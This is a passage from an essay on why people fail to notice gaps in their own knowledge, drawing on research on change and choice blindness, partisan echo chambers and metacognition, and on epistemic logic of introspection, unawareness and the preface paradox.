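People also miss things that are in plain view. *Change Blindness* (Simons and Ambinder, 2005) describes an experiment in which a stranger stopped someone to talk, two people carried a door between them, and a different stranger took the first one's place behind it. About half of the people stopped did not notice. People who miss a change like this may still have stored information about what they saw first, but never compared it with what they saw next. In other experiments, people who had missed a change recognised the earlier object at better than chance.

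Most people expect to notice changes that viewers usually miss. Levin, Momen, Drivdahl and Simons (2000) described changes in a film to people, showed them stills, and asked whether they would have noticed. According to Verywell Mind's *Why Change Blindness Happens to Us*, 83% said yes, but only 11% of the people in the original experiments had noticed. The gap is very large, though the two figures come from different people, and the first group had been told what to look for, which may have made the changes seem obvious.

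The formula for the value of a blank shows that noticing nothing is weak evidence when you would probably have missed a change. Suppose there is a 50% chance that something in a scene has changed, and you notice nothing. If you would notice a change 83% of the time, you can be about 85% sure that nothing changed. If you would notice only 11% of the time, you can be about 53% sure, barely more than the 50% you started with.

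One common explanation is that people think vision works like a photograph and registers everything in front of them. *Change blindness blindness* found that people noticed fewer changes when they were not looking for any, though they expected to notice just as many. But people do not rely only on a theory of vision. Loussouarn, Gabriel and Proust (2011), in *Exploring the informational sources of metaperception*, had 40 students search for changes in flickering pictures and then estimate when each change had first appeared. Their estimates depended on how long they had been searching and on falsely flattering or discouraging feedback about earlier trials. In *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments*, people who had missed a change thought others were less likely to notice it than did people who had seen it.

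### Reasons for a choice they did not make

Change blindness concerns the outside world, but people can also miss a change to something they have just decided. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but in three of the fifteen pairs he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

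Participants noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raises the figure to at most 26%. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked very different. Most participants explained the choice they had not made with as much detail and confidence as they explained their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he preferred her for her dark hair.

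The same thing happens with taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), researchers secretly swapped jams and teas that people had just chosen, and the participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps. They noticed no more than half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to say so. Hall and Johansson later reported that they had also described the experiment, as if it were hypothetical, to participants who had noticed nothing, and asked whether they would spot such a swap. 84% said they would.

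Choice blindness doesn't show that people never know why they choose things. The choice of face mattered little, and participants with only a slight preference had little to compare the wrong photograph with. Some gave reasons that clearly referred to the original face, such as its smile when the face in their hand was solemn, so they had kept some memory of the real choice. But most participants had no sign that their explanation was not a memory. It came to mind easily and fitted the photograph in front of them.

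In *Being No One* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls this sort of limit "autoepistemic closure". People are aware of the results of their mental processing but can't observe the earlier stages that produced them. For example, someone looking at a face isn't aware of the work their brain did to construct what they see. Metzinger argues that because they can't observe this work, the result seems to them to be simply how things are.

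Metzinger's closure is easy to confuse with epistemic closure in the sense used here. Metzinger's term describes a limit on what people can observe about themselves, while epistemic closure is an assumption people make about what they would know. The limit helps explain why the assumption is so hard to check. John can't watch his memory fail to store a face, so he has no direct way to find out how often this happens.

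Metzinger's idea also explains why an inference, such as the feeling of knowing, can feel like direct knowledge, and why people can't correct such errors just by introspecting harder. Otherwise it mostly describes the problem without explaining it. People notice 13% of swapped photographs and about half of swapped strangers, but the earlier stages are hidden in both cases, so the idea does not predict the difference. It also does not explain why the man who had two strokes knew he was blind after the first but not after the second.

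## Does failed monitoring keep people inside closed systems of belief?

In 2010 the writer Julian Sanchez gave "epistemic closure" a political meaning. He thought American conservatives had built a network of blogs, radio programmes, magazines and television channels that promoted one another's stories. The New Republic's *The Right And Epistemic Closure* quotes a passage in which he wrote that people inside the network could dismiss any conflicting report simply because it came from the liberal media.

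In *A Coda on Closure* (2010), Sanchez explains that he used "epistemic closure" to describe a property of a group, and avoided "closed-minded" because it describes individuals. He adds that people in such a group are often far too willing to entertain outlandish new ideas, as long as the ideas come from a trusted source. He thought nobody was more closed than student Marxists who distrust every word in the corporate press, and he was not trying to prove that the right was worse than the left.

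Sanchez said that his phrase had nothing to do with the philosophers' principle about entailment. Its meaning is closer to the assumption "if it were so, I would know". People learn most of what they know about politics from others, so there the assumption usually takes the form "if it were so, I would have heard".

### If it were true, I would have heard

The philosopher Sandy Goldberg, writing in the Illinois Times, recalls telling a friend that extreme poverty had fallen sharply worldwide over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, reasoning that he would have heard by now. Goldberg calls this inference the "no news shortcut" and thinks it is often reasonable. For example, if you haven't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it probably hasn't.

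The shortcut works only if reporters can find out the facts, they publish them, and their reports reach you. Suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time. You would then hear about only about 51% of the events that happen. If you initially thought an event had a 50% chance of having happened, hearing nothing should make you about 67% sure that it didn't, by the same formula that applied to John's memory for faces.

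Partisan news outlets are more likely to report a story if it embarrasses the other side. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla call this partisan coverage filtering, which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describes as reporting information selectively according to whether it benefits one's own side. Suppose each party has ten scandals in a year, and a channel reports nine of the other party's and three of its own party's. A viewer who thinks the coverage is nearly complete will conclude that the other party is three times as corrupt, even if every report is true. The viewer cannot tell from the three stories that seven more went unreported. Similarly, people who read only one side's arguments about merging two schools felt as well informed as those who had read both sides' arguments.

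The assumption can also make people reject things they *have* heard. Goldberg imagines a devoted viewer of Fox News, the conservative television channel, who dismisses reliable reports about climate change because Fox has not carried them. John, by contrast, had heard nothing and used the assumption only to interpret that absence.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, other voices are missing, perhaps by accident. Someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics might hear about every new development in opera but not hear that their country is sliding into fascism. In an echo chamber, people may hear other voices but have learned to distrust them.

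Sanchez's idea is closer to an echo chamber by Nguyen's definitions, although Cohen (2010) described it as an information bubble in *No Closure in the 'Epistemic Closure' Debate*. Sanchez accepted that readers of partisan websites also visited the other side's sites, but thought they read those sites much as one might read the North Korean state news agency.

Exposure to the missing information should get people out of a bubble, because they have no reason to reject it. Nguyen thinks the same exposure may do nothing to an echo chamber, or even strengthen it. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a politician took a bribe, and a newspaper reports that he did. If you believe the paper would print such a story 80% of the time when it was true and 5% of the time when it was false, you should now be 80% sure. If you believe the paper hates the politician and would print the story 80% of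 the time either way, you should stay at 20%. You have reasoned correctly in both cases. And if your usual sources had warned you that the paper was about to smear him, the story may make you trust those sources more.

Agreement among trusted sources adds to the problem. In *Frum & Greenwald on Epistemic Closure* (2010), Sanchez notes that a false claim seems credible once four or five friendly outlets have echoed it. Suppose a claim starts at even odds of being true, and one outlet's report raises them to 3 to 1. Five equally good and independent reports would raise the odds to 243 to 1, but if four of the outlets copied the first, the odds are still 3 to 1. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the same newspaper to check that the first was right. The same mistake is harder to notice with copied news stories, because they do not look like copies.

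According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, Broockman and Kalla divided 763 regular Fox viewers into two groups in 2020 and paid the 304 people in one group $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. That group watched about 5.8 hours a week in September. After four weeks, PolitiFact reports, its members knew more about Donald Trump's positions than the other group and believed less misinformation about Joe Biden. They learned from a channel that Fox had taught them to distrust, though they did not become typical CNN viewers.

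This result is awkward for Nguyen, who relies on research that treats Fox as part of an echo chamber. Perhaps most Fox viewers are in a bubble rather than an echo chamber, or perhaps distrust weakens when people watch the other side for hours instead of seeing a single headline from it. The most distrustful viewers may also have refused to take part. Even those who did take part had to be paid to change channels, so this remedy is of limited use to the people who need it.

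Online bubbles may be less common than people suppose. Figà Talamanca and Arfini (2022) conclude in *Through the Newsfeed Glass* that most studies find little evidence of algorithms hiding opposing views from internet users. In several studies, Google users' past searches and locations did not affect the news results they saw. Some research found polarisation among people who did see the other side's views, so a bubble cannot explain their polarisation.

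### What dots can show about dogmatism

Besides trust and filtering, another possible reason some people stay inside a closed system is that they are worse at noticing when they are wrong. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, tested this with a task unrelated to politics. Americans saw two patches of flickering dots, chose the one with more dots, and said how confident they were. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each person would be right about 71% of the time, and paid people more for confidence that matched their accuracy.

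The participants also filled in political questionnaires. "Radical" here refers mainly to how people hold their beliefs. People scored high on dogmatic intolerance if they agreed with statements such as "My opinions are right and will stand the test of time". Those at both ends of the political spectrum scored higher than those in the middle, though a person with extreme but tentative opinions would not count as dogmatic.

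In a second task, people saw another set of dots after making their choice, then rated their confidence in it. The extra dots always favoured the correct patch, so they should have made people surer when they were right and less sure when wrong. The table shows how each measure was related to dogmatic intolerance, using standardised coefficients, which can be read roughly as correlations.

| | First sample (381 people) | Second sample (417 people) |
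|---|---|---|
| Insight (telling right choices from wrong ones) | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Losing confidence when the extra dots showed an error | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Gaining confidence when the extra dots agreed | 0.06 (n.s.) | −0.09 (n.s.) |
| General overconfidence | 0.07 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |

(Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.)

Dogmatic people did about as well on the dot task as anyone else and were no more confident overall, but their confidence was a poorer guide to when they were wrong. The results for authoritarianism, the other part of the researchers' definition of radicalism, were similar but mostly weaker. More conservative people were slightly overconfident in both samples, but did not have reliably less insight into when they were wrong.

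These effects are tiny. Insight explained about 1% of the differences in dogmatism. About 54% of the more dogmatic half of the population would be in the less insightful half, compared with 50% by chance. The true link may be stronger, because 60 judgments give only a noisy measure of one person's insight. If Rollwage and colleagues' measure is about as unreliable as the M-ratio was in Rahnev's tests, the true correlation could be twice as large, but insight would still explain only about 6% of the differences.

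In the researchers' best model, dogmatic people weigh the extra dots as much as other people do, but having made a choice adds more to their confidence in it. They therefore need stronger contrary evidence to change their minds, which is not quite the same as ignoring it. This model was only modestly better than its rivals.

*Why metacognition matters in politically contested domains* (Fischer and Fleming, 2024) describes a 2020 experiment by Rollwage and others on how the brain processes evidence after a choice. When people were highly confident in their choice, their brains took in further evidence that supported it but almost none that contradicted it. This was true of people in general, so anyone who becomes very sure of something false will have trouble correcting it.

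The other study, *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* (Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues, 2020), concerns control. It let people give up a few points for a second, clearer look at the dots before their final answer. In samples of 370 and 364 people, the more dogmatic participants chose the second look less often (coefficients of −0.15 and −0.10). The difference was largest when they were unsure, and looking again less often made their final answers less accurate. They reported about as much uncertainty as other people but acted on it less. They may therefore have noticed a gap in their knowledge without trying to fill it, which is a different failure from not noticing the gap. Political extremity had no consistent link with how often people looked again.

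The dot task is useful because people have no stake in the answers, so a dogmatic person who overrates a wrong one is not protecting a belief or repeating something from the news. For the same reason, the task cannot show how much insight matters when people do care. Rollwage and colleagues suggest that their result is a lower bound, since insight into political reasoning should be more closely related to political beliefs. This is less convincing because insight in one domain often correlates only weakly with insight in another.

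Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*. They asked 500 Americans to judge 140 headlines, half of them false, and rate their confidence in each judgment. They had predicted that strong partisans would have less insight into their own accuracy than weak ones, but found no reliable difference. With a politically balanced set of 64 headlines, strong partisans had slightly more insight. The average M-ratio was 0.86, so people used most of the information behind their judgments when rating their confidence.

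This counts against the broader idea that committed partisans cannot tell which of their beliefs are shaky. It does not refute Rollwage and colleagues, because a strong partisan need not be dogmatic. But Dobbs and colleagues go too far when they say that people who believe misinformation are aware that they might be wrong. An M-ratio shows that people were less confident in their errors than in their correct answers, not that they had serious doubts. Like Piet in the invented quiz, someone can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be 90% sure of the wrong ones.

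### Insight into disputed science

Other studies ask people directly about disputed scientific subjects. In 2019 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that the most extreme opponents of genetically modified foods knew the least about science and genetics but thought they understood these foods best. They did not find this pattern for climate change. In 2022 Nicholas Light, Fernbach and others found a pattern similar to the one for genetically modified foods when they combined seven issues on which scientists largely agree, and also in attitudes to Covid vaccines and precautions.

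These results resemble the popular version of the Dunning–Kruger effect. But the researchers compared quiz scores with people's ratings of their overall understanding. Ratings of confidence in single answers can look quite different, as they did when hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid. An opponent of genetically modified food may feel well informed after years of reading about its dangers, and still be unsure whether a particular statement about genes is true.

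People may have too little confidence in what they know about climate change. Fischer and others asked members of the German public true-or-false questions about climate science and about less political subjects, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. According to Fischer and Fleming, people's confidence was a good guide to what they knew about general science but not to what they knew about climate. Later evidence suggests that this is because people doubt true claims about the climate, rather than being too sure of false ones. Years of hearing both sides dispute a fact could easily make someone doubt it, even if their own monitoring works normally.

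How information is presented also matters. Political decision-makers read graphs from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change less accurately when higher bars stood for lower quantities, and their confidence became a worse guide to whether they had read them correctly. Misleading cues in the graphs caused this, not a change in any lasting capacity for insight.

Some evidence connects insight with what people do. Fischer and Fleming report that people with less insight into their knowledge of Covid followed public health advice less and were less willing to be vaccinated, even after accounting for their knowledge and politics. In another study, climate sceptics had less insight on an unrelated perceptual task and were less likely to revise their beliefs when they read contrary evidence. Fischer and Fleming describe the effects throughout this research as small.

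*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, goes further and suggests that metacognition has a fundamental role in rigid beliefs. It cites a brain-imaging study in which decisions about political issues that people held as moral convictions produced a stronger brain response in those with poor insight into their performance on a perceptual task. But this correlation can't show whether poor insight makes people rigid, whether rigid people take less care over confidence ratings, or whether something else causes both. *The cognitive and perceptual correlates of ideological attitudes* links ideology to many other traits that could be a shared cause, including impulsivity and how quickly people accumulate evidence.

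### Other reasons for staying inside

People may stop looking because they dislike being unsure. In the 1990s the psychologists Donna Webster and Arie Kruglanski developed a questionnaire to measure the need for closure, a desire for a definite answer instead of ambiguity. This need is a motive, whereas epistemic closure is an assumption about what one would know. It could explain why dogmatic people bought fewer second looks at the dots, even if they judged their own uncertainty accurately. One could also argue that people who hate ambiguity should have bought more. *The Role of Flexibility in the Formation and Maintenance of Extreme Beliefs*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis of 133,796 people in which conservatives had a greater need for certainty and closure than liberals. Some researchers think such differences shrink at the political extremes.

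Motivated reasoning may also play a part, with people accepting weak evidence for a conclusion they like and looking for faults in strong evidence against it. In the headline study, Republicans tended to call stories that favoured their party true, but Democrats did not do the same for theirs. Motivated reasoning could explain the Republican result, but so could filtering, because someone who has heard many similar stories from trusted sources will find another one plausible whether or not they want it to be true.

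Loyalty can matter more than belief. Sanchez reports that when the conservative writer Jim Manzi criticised the climate chapter of a popular conservative book, a contributor to the website RedState defended the book by arguing that people at war also need to inspire their troops. The contributor added that he did not care whether every statistic in two conservative classics was correct, because the principles were. He had noticed that the books might contain errors and decided that it did not matter much.

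The explanation that best fits the other evidence on monitoring is that people put reasonable trust in bad sources. Nobody can check most of what they believe about vaccines or foreign wars, so everyone has to rely on others. Nguyen argues that someone who grew up in an echo chamber may follow good intellectual habits and still be led further astray. Rollwage and colleagues similarly concede that resisting new information could be sensible for someone with grounds to distrust it. Such a person's monitoring may be working well. Their answers feel like knowledge because they come to mind easily and agree with one another, as true answers usually do.

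Poor insight could still make things worse, by leaving people surer of their errors than they should be. But the best evidence that it does is a set of small correlations, and paying Fox viewers to watch CNN changed their beliefs without any attempt to improve their insight. Nobody has yet shown that better insight would help people out of a closed system of belief. Fischer and Fleming consider it an open question whether training can improve people's awareness of their own fallibility at all. Just asking people to reflect on their certainty may even backfire. *Rating our certainty*, a 2026 study, tested whether rating their confidence would make people's beliefs less extreme, and reports that it amplified polarisation instead.

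## Can anyone be sure of knowing everything they do not know?

The mistakes described so far come from how human memory and attention work and from the sources people trust. Someone with a perfect memory, perfect logic and honest sources would avoid most of them. Whether such a person would also know about every gap in their knowledge is a question for epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief.

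### Negative introspection

In logicians' usual model of knowledge, a person knows that *p*, written K*p*, if *p* is true in every possible situation that fits her information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. A hen in the yard would always cluck, and a dog would never bark. There are four possible situations: a hen, a dog, both or neither. If Zoe hears clucking, only two are left, a hen alone and a hen with a dog. So she knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog. She also knows that she doesn't know about the dog, because she would be unable to tell in either situation.

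Zoe's knowledge about the dog fits a principle called negative introspection:

If I do not know *p*, then I know that I do not know *p*. (In symbols, ¬K*p* → K¬K*p*, where ¬ means "not".)

If this were true of everybody, every unknown would be a known unknown. It is true in Zoe's model, which uses S5, a logic popular in economics and computer science. But Zoe has no false beliefs about her yard, and the model contains nothing she has not thought of.

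A single false belief that someone takes for knowledge is enough to refute the principle. Consider the student who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia:

1. Nobody can know something false, so the student does not know that Sydney is the capital.
2. By negative introspection, the student knows that they do not know it.
3. People believe what they know, so the student believes that they do not know it.
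4. But the student takes the belief for knowledge, so they also believe that they *do* know it.

By this reasoning, nobody could be confidently wrong without contradicting themselves. The student who writes "Sydney" and moves on is wrong but has no contradictory beliefs, so negative introspection is false. Halpern, in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?*, discusses a formal version of the argument and suggests that the faulty assumption could be the one in line 3, that knowing something implies believing it. But according to San, in *KK, Knowledge, Knowability*, philosophers almost unanimously reject negative introspection.

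San also gives an argument that does not depend on what people believe about their own knowledge. San uses the example of a brain in a vat, but the argument also applies to F.D., the woman who did not realise that her left arm was paralysed. Suppose that people whose arms work know that they work, and that F.D. was aware of this. If she had known that she did not know her arm worked, she could have concluded that it was paralysed. She could not reach that conclusion, so she did not know that she did not know her arm worked.

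### Ignorance of ignorance

Without negative introspection, people can be ignorant without knowing it. Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, examines what they can know about this condition. He distinguishes three states:

- First-order ignorance: Joan does not know that *p* is true, and does not know that it is false.
- Rumsfeld ignorance: Joan is ignorant whether *p*, and does not know that she is.
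- Second-order ignorance: Joan is ignorant *whether* she is ignorant. She does not know that she is, and does not know that she isn't.

Zoe has only first-order ignorance about the dog. The student has Rumsfeld ignorance about Sydney.

Joan can never know, of a particular statement, that she is Rumsfeld ignorant of it. Suppose that she did:

1. Joan knows this: "I am ignorant whether *p*, and I do not know that I am."
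2. So she knows the first half, that she is ignorant whether *p*.
3. What she knows is true, so the second half is true, and she does *not* know that she is ignorant whether *p*.
4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other.

The proof assumes only that what people know is true, and that someone who knows two things together knows each of them. It therefore applies even to a perfect reasoner. It has the same form as a proof that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963, which San says Alonzo Church had discovered earlier as an anonymous referee. Fitch's proof shows that nobody can know a truth of the form "*p*, and I do not know that *p*". In an example from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance*, I can know that I don't know whether Betty has a Buick, but I can't know both that she has one *and* that I don't know it.

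Fine's other results require positive introspection, the principle that if I know *p*, I know that I know it. The logic S4 combines this with the rule that whatever people know is true. In S4, if Joan knew the answer to a question, she would know that she knew it, so she could not be ignorant whether she was ignorant. Second-order ignorance therefore implies first-order ignorance, and it is equivalent to Rumsfeld ignorance. So Joan can't know about her second-order ignorance either, which makes her third-order ignorant, and so on without end. Fine calls this a black hole. On any question, Joan either knows the answer, knows that she does not, or is ignorant at every level.

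In S4, Joan can't even know that a short list contains a statement of which she is Rumsfeld ignorant. Suppose she knows this about a list of two statements, and that, unknown to her, the first is such a statement. She doesn't know that she is ignorant about the first, so for all she knows, she knows the answer to it. If she knew the answer, she would know that she knew it, and would conclude that she must be Rumsfeld ignorant of the second. But nobody can know that about a particular statement. The same reasoning works for a list of any finite length, by eliminating one statement at a time.

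This is hard to accept, because people make such admissions all the time. The elimination resembles the paradox of the surprise examination, in which pupils seem to prove that their teacher cannot surprise them with an exam next term. They rule out the last day, then the day before it, and so on back to the first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* describes a popular diagnosis: the pupils need to know that the first step works, know that they know it, and so on, for more levels than people's knowledge has. If this diagnosis is right, positive introspection is false.

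### Do people know what they know?

Positive introspection would rule out unknown knowns, just as negative introspection would rule out unknown unknowns. One reason to doubt positive introspection is that people sometimes deny knowing an answer and then recognise it. Another is that young children and animals seem to know things without having a concept of knowledge. The logician Jaakko Hintikka, who defended the principle in 1962, later explained that he meant an idealised kind of knowledge, based on evidence so strong that no further inquiry could give the person a reason to stop believing. Ordinary knowledge rarely rests on such strong evidence.

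The most influential objection is Timothy Williamson's. San illustrates it with a tree that you see from a distance. Suppose the tree is 100 inches tall, and you can rule out heights two inches too great but not heights one inch too great.

1. You know that the tree is not 102 inches tall.
2. By positive introspection, you know that you know this.
3. You know the limits of your eyesight. If the tree were 101 inches tall, you could not rule out 102.
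4. You have ruled out 102, so you can conclude that the tree is not 101 inches tall.
5. By repeating the argument, you can conclude that it is not 100 inches tall. But it is.

Williamson rejects line 2. Others think the error is elsewhere. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) argues that the key premise is ambiguous and does not support his conclusion when properly stated. Some philosophers also reject the principle behind his wider argument, that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. Suppose you pour yourself a glass of water, and the person beside you would have poisoned it if she had not just won the lottery. You could easily have been wrong in thinking that the water was pure, but you arguably know that it is.

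If Williamson is right, there is no black hole, and Joan may be able to know that she is second-order ignorant. She still can't know that she is Rumsfeld ignorant of a particular statement, because the proof that she can't does not use positive introspection.

A more modest view is that people do not always know what they know and what they don't, but always *could* know it. San proves that if people can always know that they know something when they do, and that they don't when they don't, then both introspection principles follow in full, so this view is less modest than it looks.

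### Things one has never thought of

The student has a false belief about Sydney, but the parents with the newborn baby have never thought about blind cords. Standard epistemic logic cannot represent this difference. It starts with a fixed list of basic statements, such as "there is a hen in the yard", and assumes that everyone in the model understands them all. It also implies that people know whatever is true in every possible situation. The parents would therefore know that a blind cord either can strangle a baby or cannot, even though they have never thought about it.

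Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed a logic in which people must be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs about it. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, explain the later version. Each person has, in each possible situation, a set of statements that they are aware of. A*p* means that *p* is in the set, and X*p* means that the person knows *p* explicitly:

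X*p* = K*p* and A*p*

The parents know the statement about the blind cord only implicitly (K), because they are not aware of it (A). For the same reason, they do not explicitly know that they do not know whether cords are dangerous. So negative introspection fails for explicit knowledge even though the parents have no false belief about cords.

The logic does not limit what the set can contain. "Aware" can mean that someone is familiar with every term in a statement, or that they could work out whether it is true in a given time. This makes the logic flexible, but psychologists still have to explain why people think of outlets and not blind cords.

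### Watson and the quiet night

Economists have a practical interest in unawareness, because people who sign contracts cannot provide for events they have not foreseen. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone who has a house built and never considers that city regulations might forbid the driveway they want. Some economists had hoped to model such cases by dropping negative introspection, without adding a separate awareness set.

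Dekel and colleagues illustrate the idea with a Sherlock Holmes story of their own, in which the dog barks if a man breaks in and the cat howls if a strange dog gets in. Holmes hears neither and concludes there was no intruder, a lack-of-knowledge inference. Watson does not see that the silence means anything.

| What happened | What Watson hears | What Watson considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| A man broke in | The dog barks | A man broke in |
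| A dog got in | The cat howls | A dog got in |
| Nobody came | Nothing | Any of the three |

On the quiet night, Watson does not know that a man broke in. He also does not know that he doesn't know it, because he has not ruled out the first row, in which he *would* know. He therefore seems unaware of the possibility.

The model leads to an absurd result because it treats statements as the same if they are true in the same rows. "Nobody came" and "Watson is unaware that a man might have broken in" are both true only in the third row. Watson is aware that perhaps nobody came, so in the model he must also be aware that he is unaware of the man.

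Dekel and colleagues prove that no standard model can avoid such problems. They ask for three things:

- Someone who is unaware of a possibility does not know that it is true, and does not know that they don't know.
- Nobody knows, of a specific possibility, that they are unaware of it.
- Someone who is unaware of a possibility is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose the person building the house is unaware of the regulations. They are then also unaware of that unawareness, so they do not know that they don't know about it. But nobody can know about their own unawareness, so it is true in every possible situation that this person doesn't know about theirs. They therefore fail to know something that is true in every situation. Standard models assume that people know everything that is true in every situation, so nobody in those models can be unaware of anything. A weaker assumption,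 that people know whatever follows from something they know, does not solve the problem. Something true in every situation follows from anything, so under this assumption a person who doesn't know it must know nothing.

The theorem applies only to possibilities people have failed to foresee. Dekel and colleagues say that a doctor fifty years earlier was unaware of AIDS, but that if asked what it was, she would surely have known that she didn't know. Some philosophers argue that standard models can still represent other kinds of unawareness.

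Dekel and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from using the same situations to describe both how the world might be and how the person thinks it might be. The person's own picture should leave out whatever they have never thought of. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) built a model that does this, with richer sets of situations for people with wider vocabularies. It meets all the requirements for unawareness proposed by then.

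Rathke (2026) argues in *Knowing that you do not know everything* that even a rational person cannot know whether she knows everything. However, Rathke assumes in the proof that people know whatever follows from what they know, so the person in it who lacks some knowledge knows nothing at all. Someone with ordinary gaps in her knowledge can easily know that she does not know everything. Zoe knows this because she knows that she doesn't know about the dog, but she still can't be sure that the dog is the only thing she has missed.

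### Errors that an author cannot name

People can't name their own current unknown unknowns, but they can have good reason to think that they have some. In 1965 the logician David Makinson described what he called the paradox of the preface. Suppose Joan has written a history book containing 300 factual statements, each of which she has checked and believes. In the preface, she writes that the remaining errors are her own, so she also believes that at least one of the 300 statements is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

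If Joan's beliefs come in degrees, she can hold them all without contradiction. Suppose she is 99% sure of each of the 300 statements, and that errors are independent. The chance that all 300 are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. She should therefore be about 95% sure that the book contains at least one error, and expect about three. She will not look for them in any particular place, because she is equally sure of every statement.

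This cannot happen in the logic of K, where anyone who knows each of several statements also knows that all of them are true. If Joan knew 299 of the statements and also knew that one of the 300 was false, she could work out which one it was. But she can be highly confident of each statement without being highly confident that all of them are true. Fine's argument about lists also depends on eliminating statements one by one with no loss of certainty, so it does not rule out Joan being 95% sure that she has an unknown unknown in her book.

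Joan may also have left out events that she has never heard of. Halpern and Rêgo's logic can express this sort of admission. They describe a doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist because he reasons that the specialist must know of a useful treatment he has never heard of. The doctor knows that he is unaware of something, but not what it is. In every situation he considers possible, the specialist knows of such a treatment, but it need not be the same one each time. In this first version of the logic, nobody could be unsure whether they had thought of everything. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) solves this problem by allowing a different language in each possible situation.

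Joan can use past surprises to estimate how many errors remain in her new book. If readers found two, three and four errors in her last three books, which were about as long, she might expect about three in this one. That estimate is probably too low because it leaves out errors that nobody reported. Smithson mentions hindsight bias, the feeling after learning something that one knew it all along. This could lower her estimate further by making her forget that some of the corrections surprised her.

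A better method is to ask two people to check the book separately. Suppose the first finds six errors and the second finds four, two of which the first also found. The second reader caught two of the first reader's six, or a third. If the second reader's four errors are also a third of all the errors in the book, there are about twelve in total. Together the readers have found eight, so about four are left.

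Biologists use similar methods to estimate how many animals or species they have not seen. In preliminary experiments that Smithson describes, people who sampled "species" from an unfamiliar environment reasoned sensibly about what it might contain, much as biologists do. But those who already had beliefs or stereotypes about the environment relied on those instead.

Joan's calculation also assumes that the two readers have different blind spots. If both learned the period from the same textbook, they will tend to find the same errors and miss the same ones. The large overlap will then suggest that few errors remain, even if both readers missed many.
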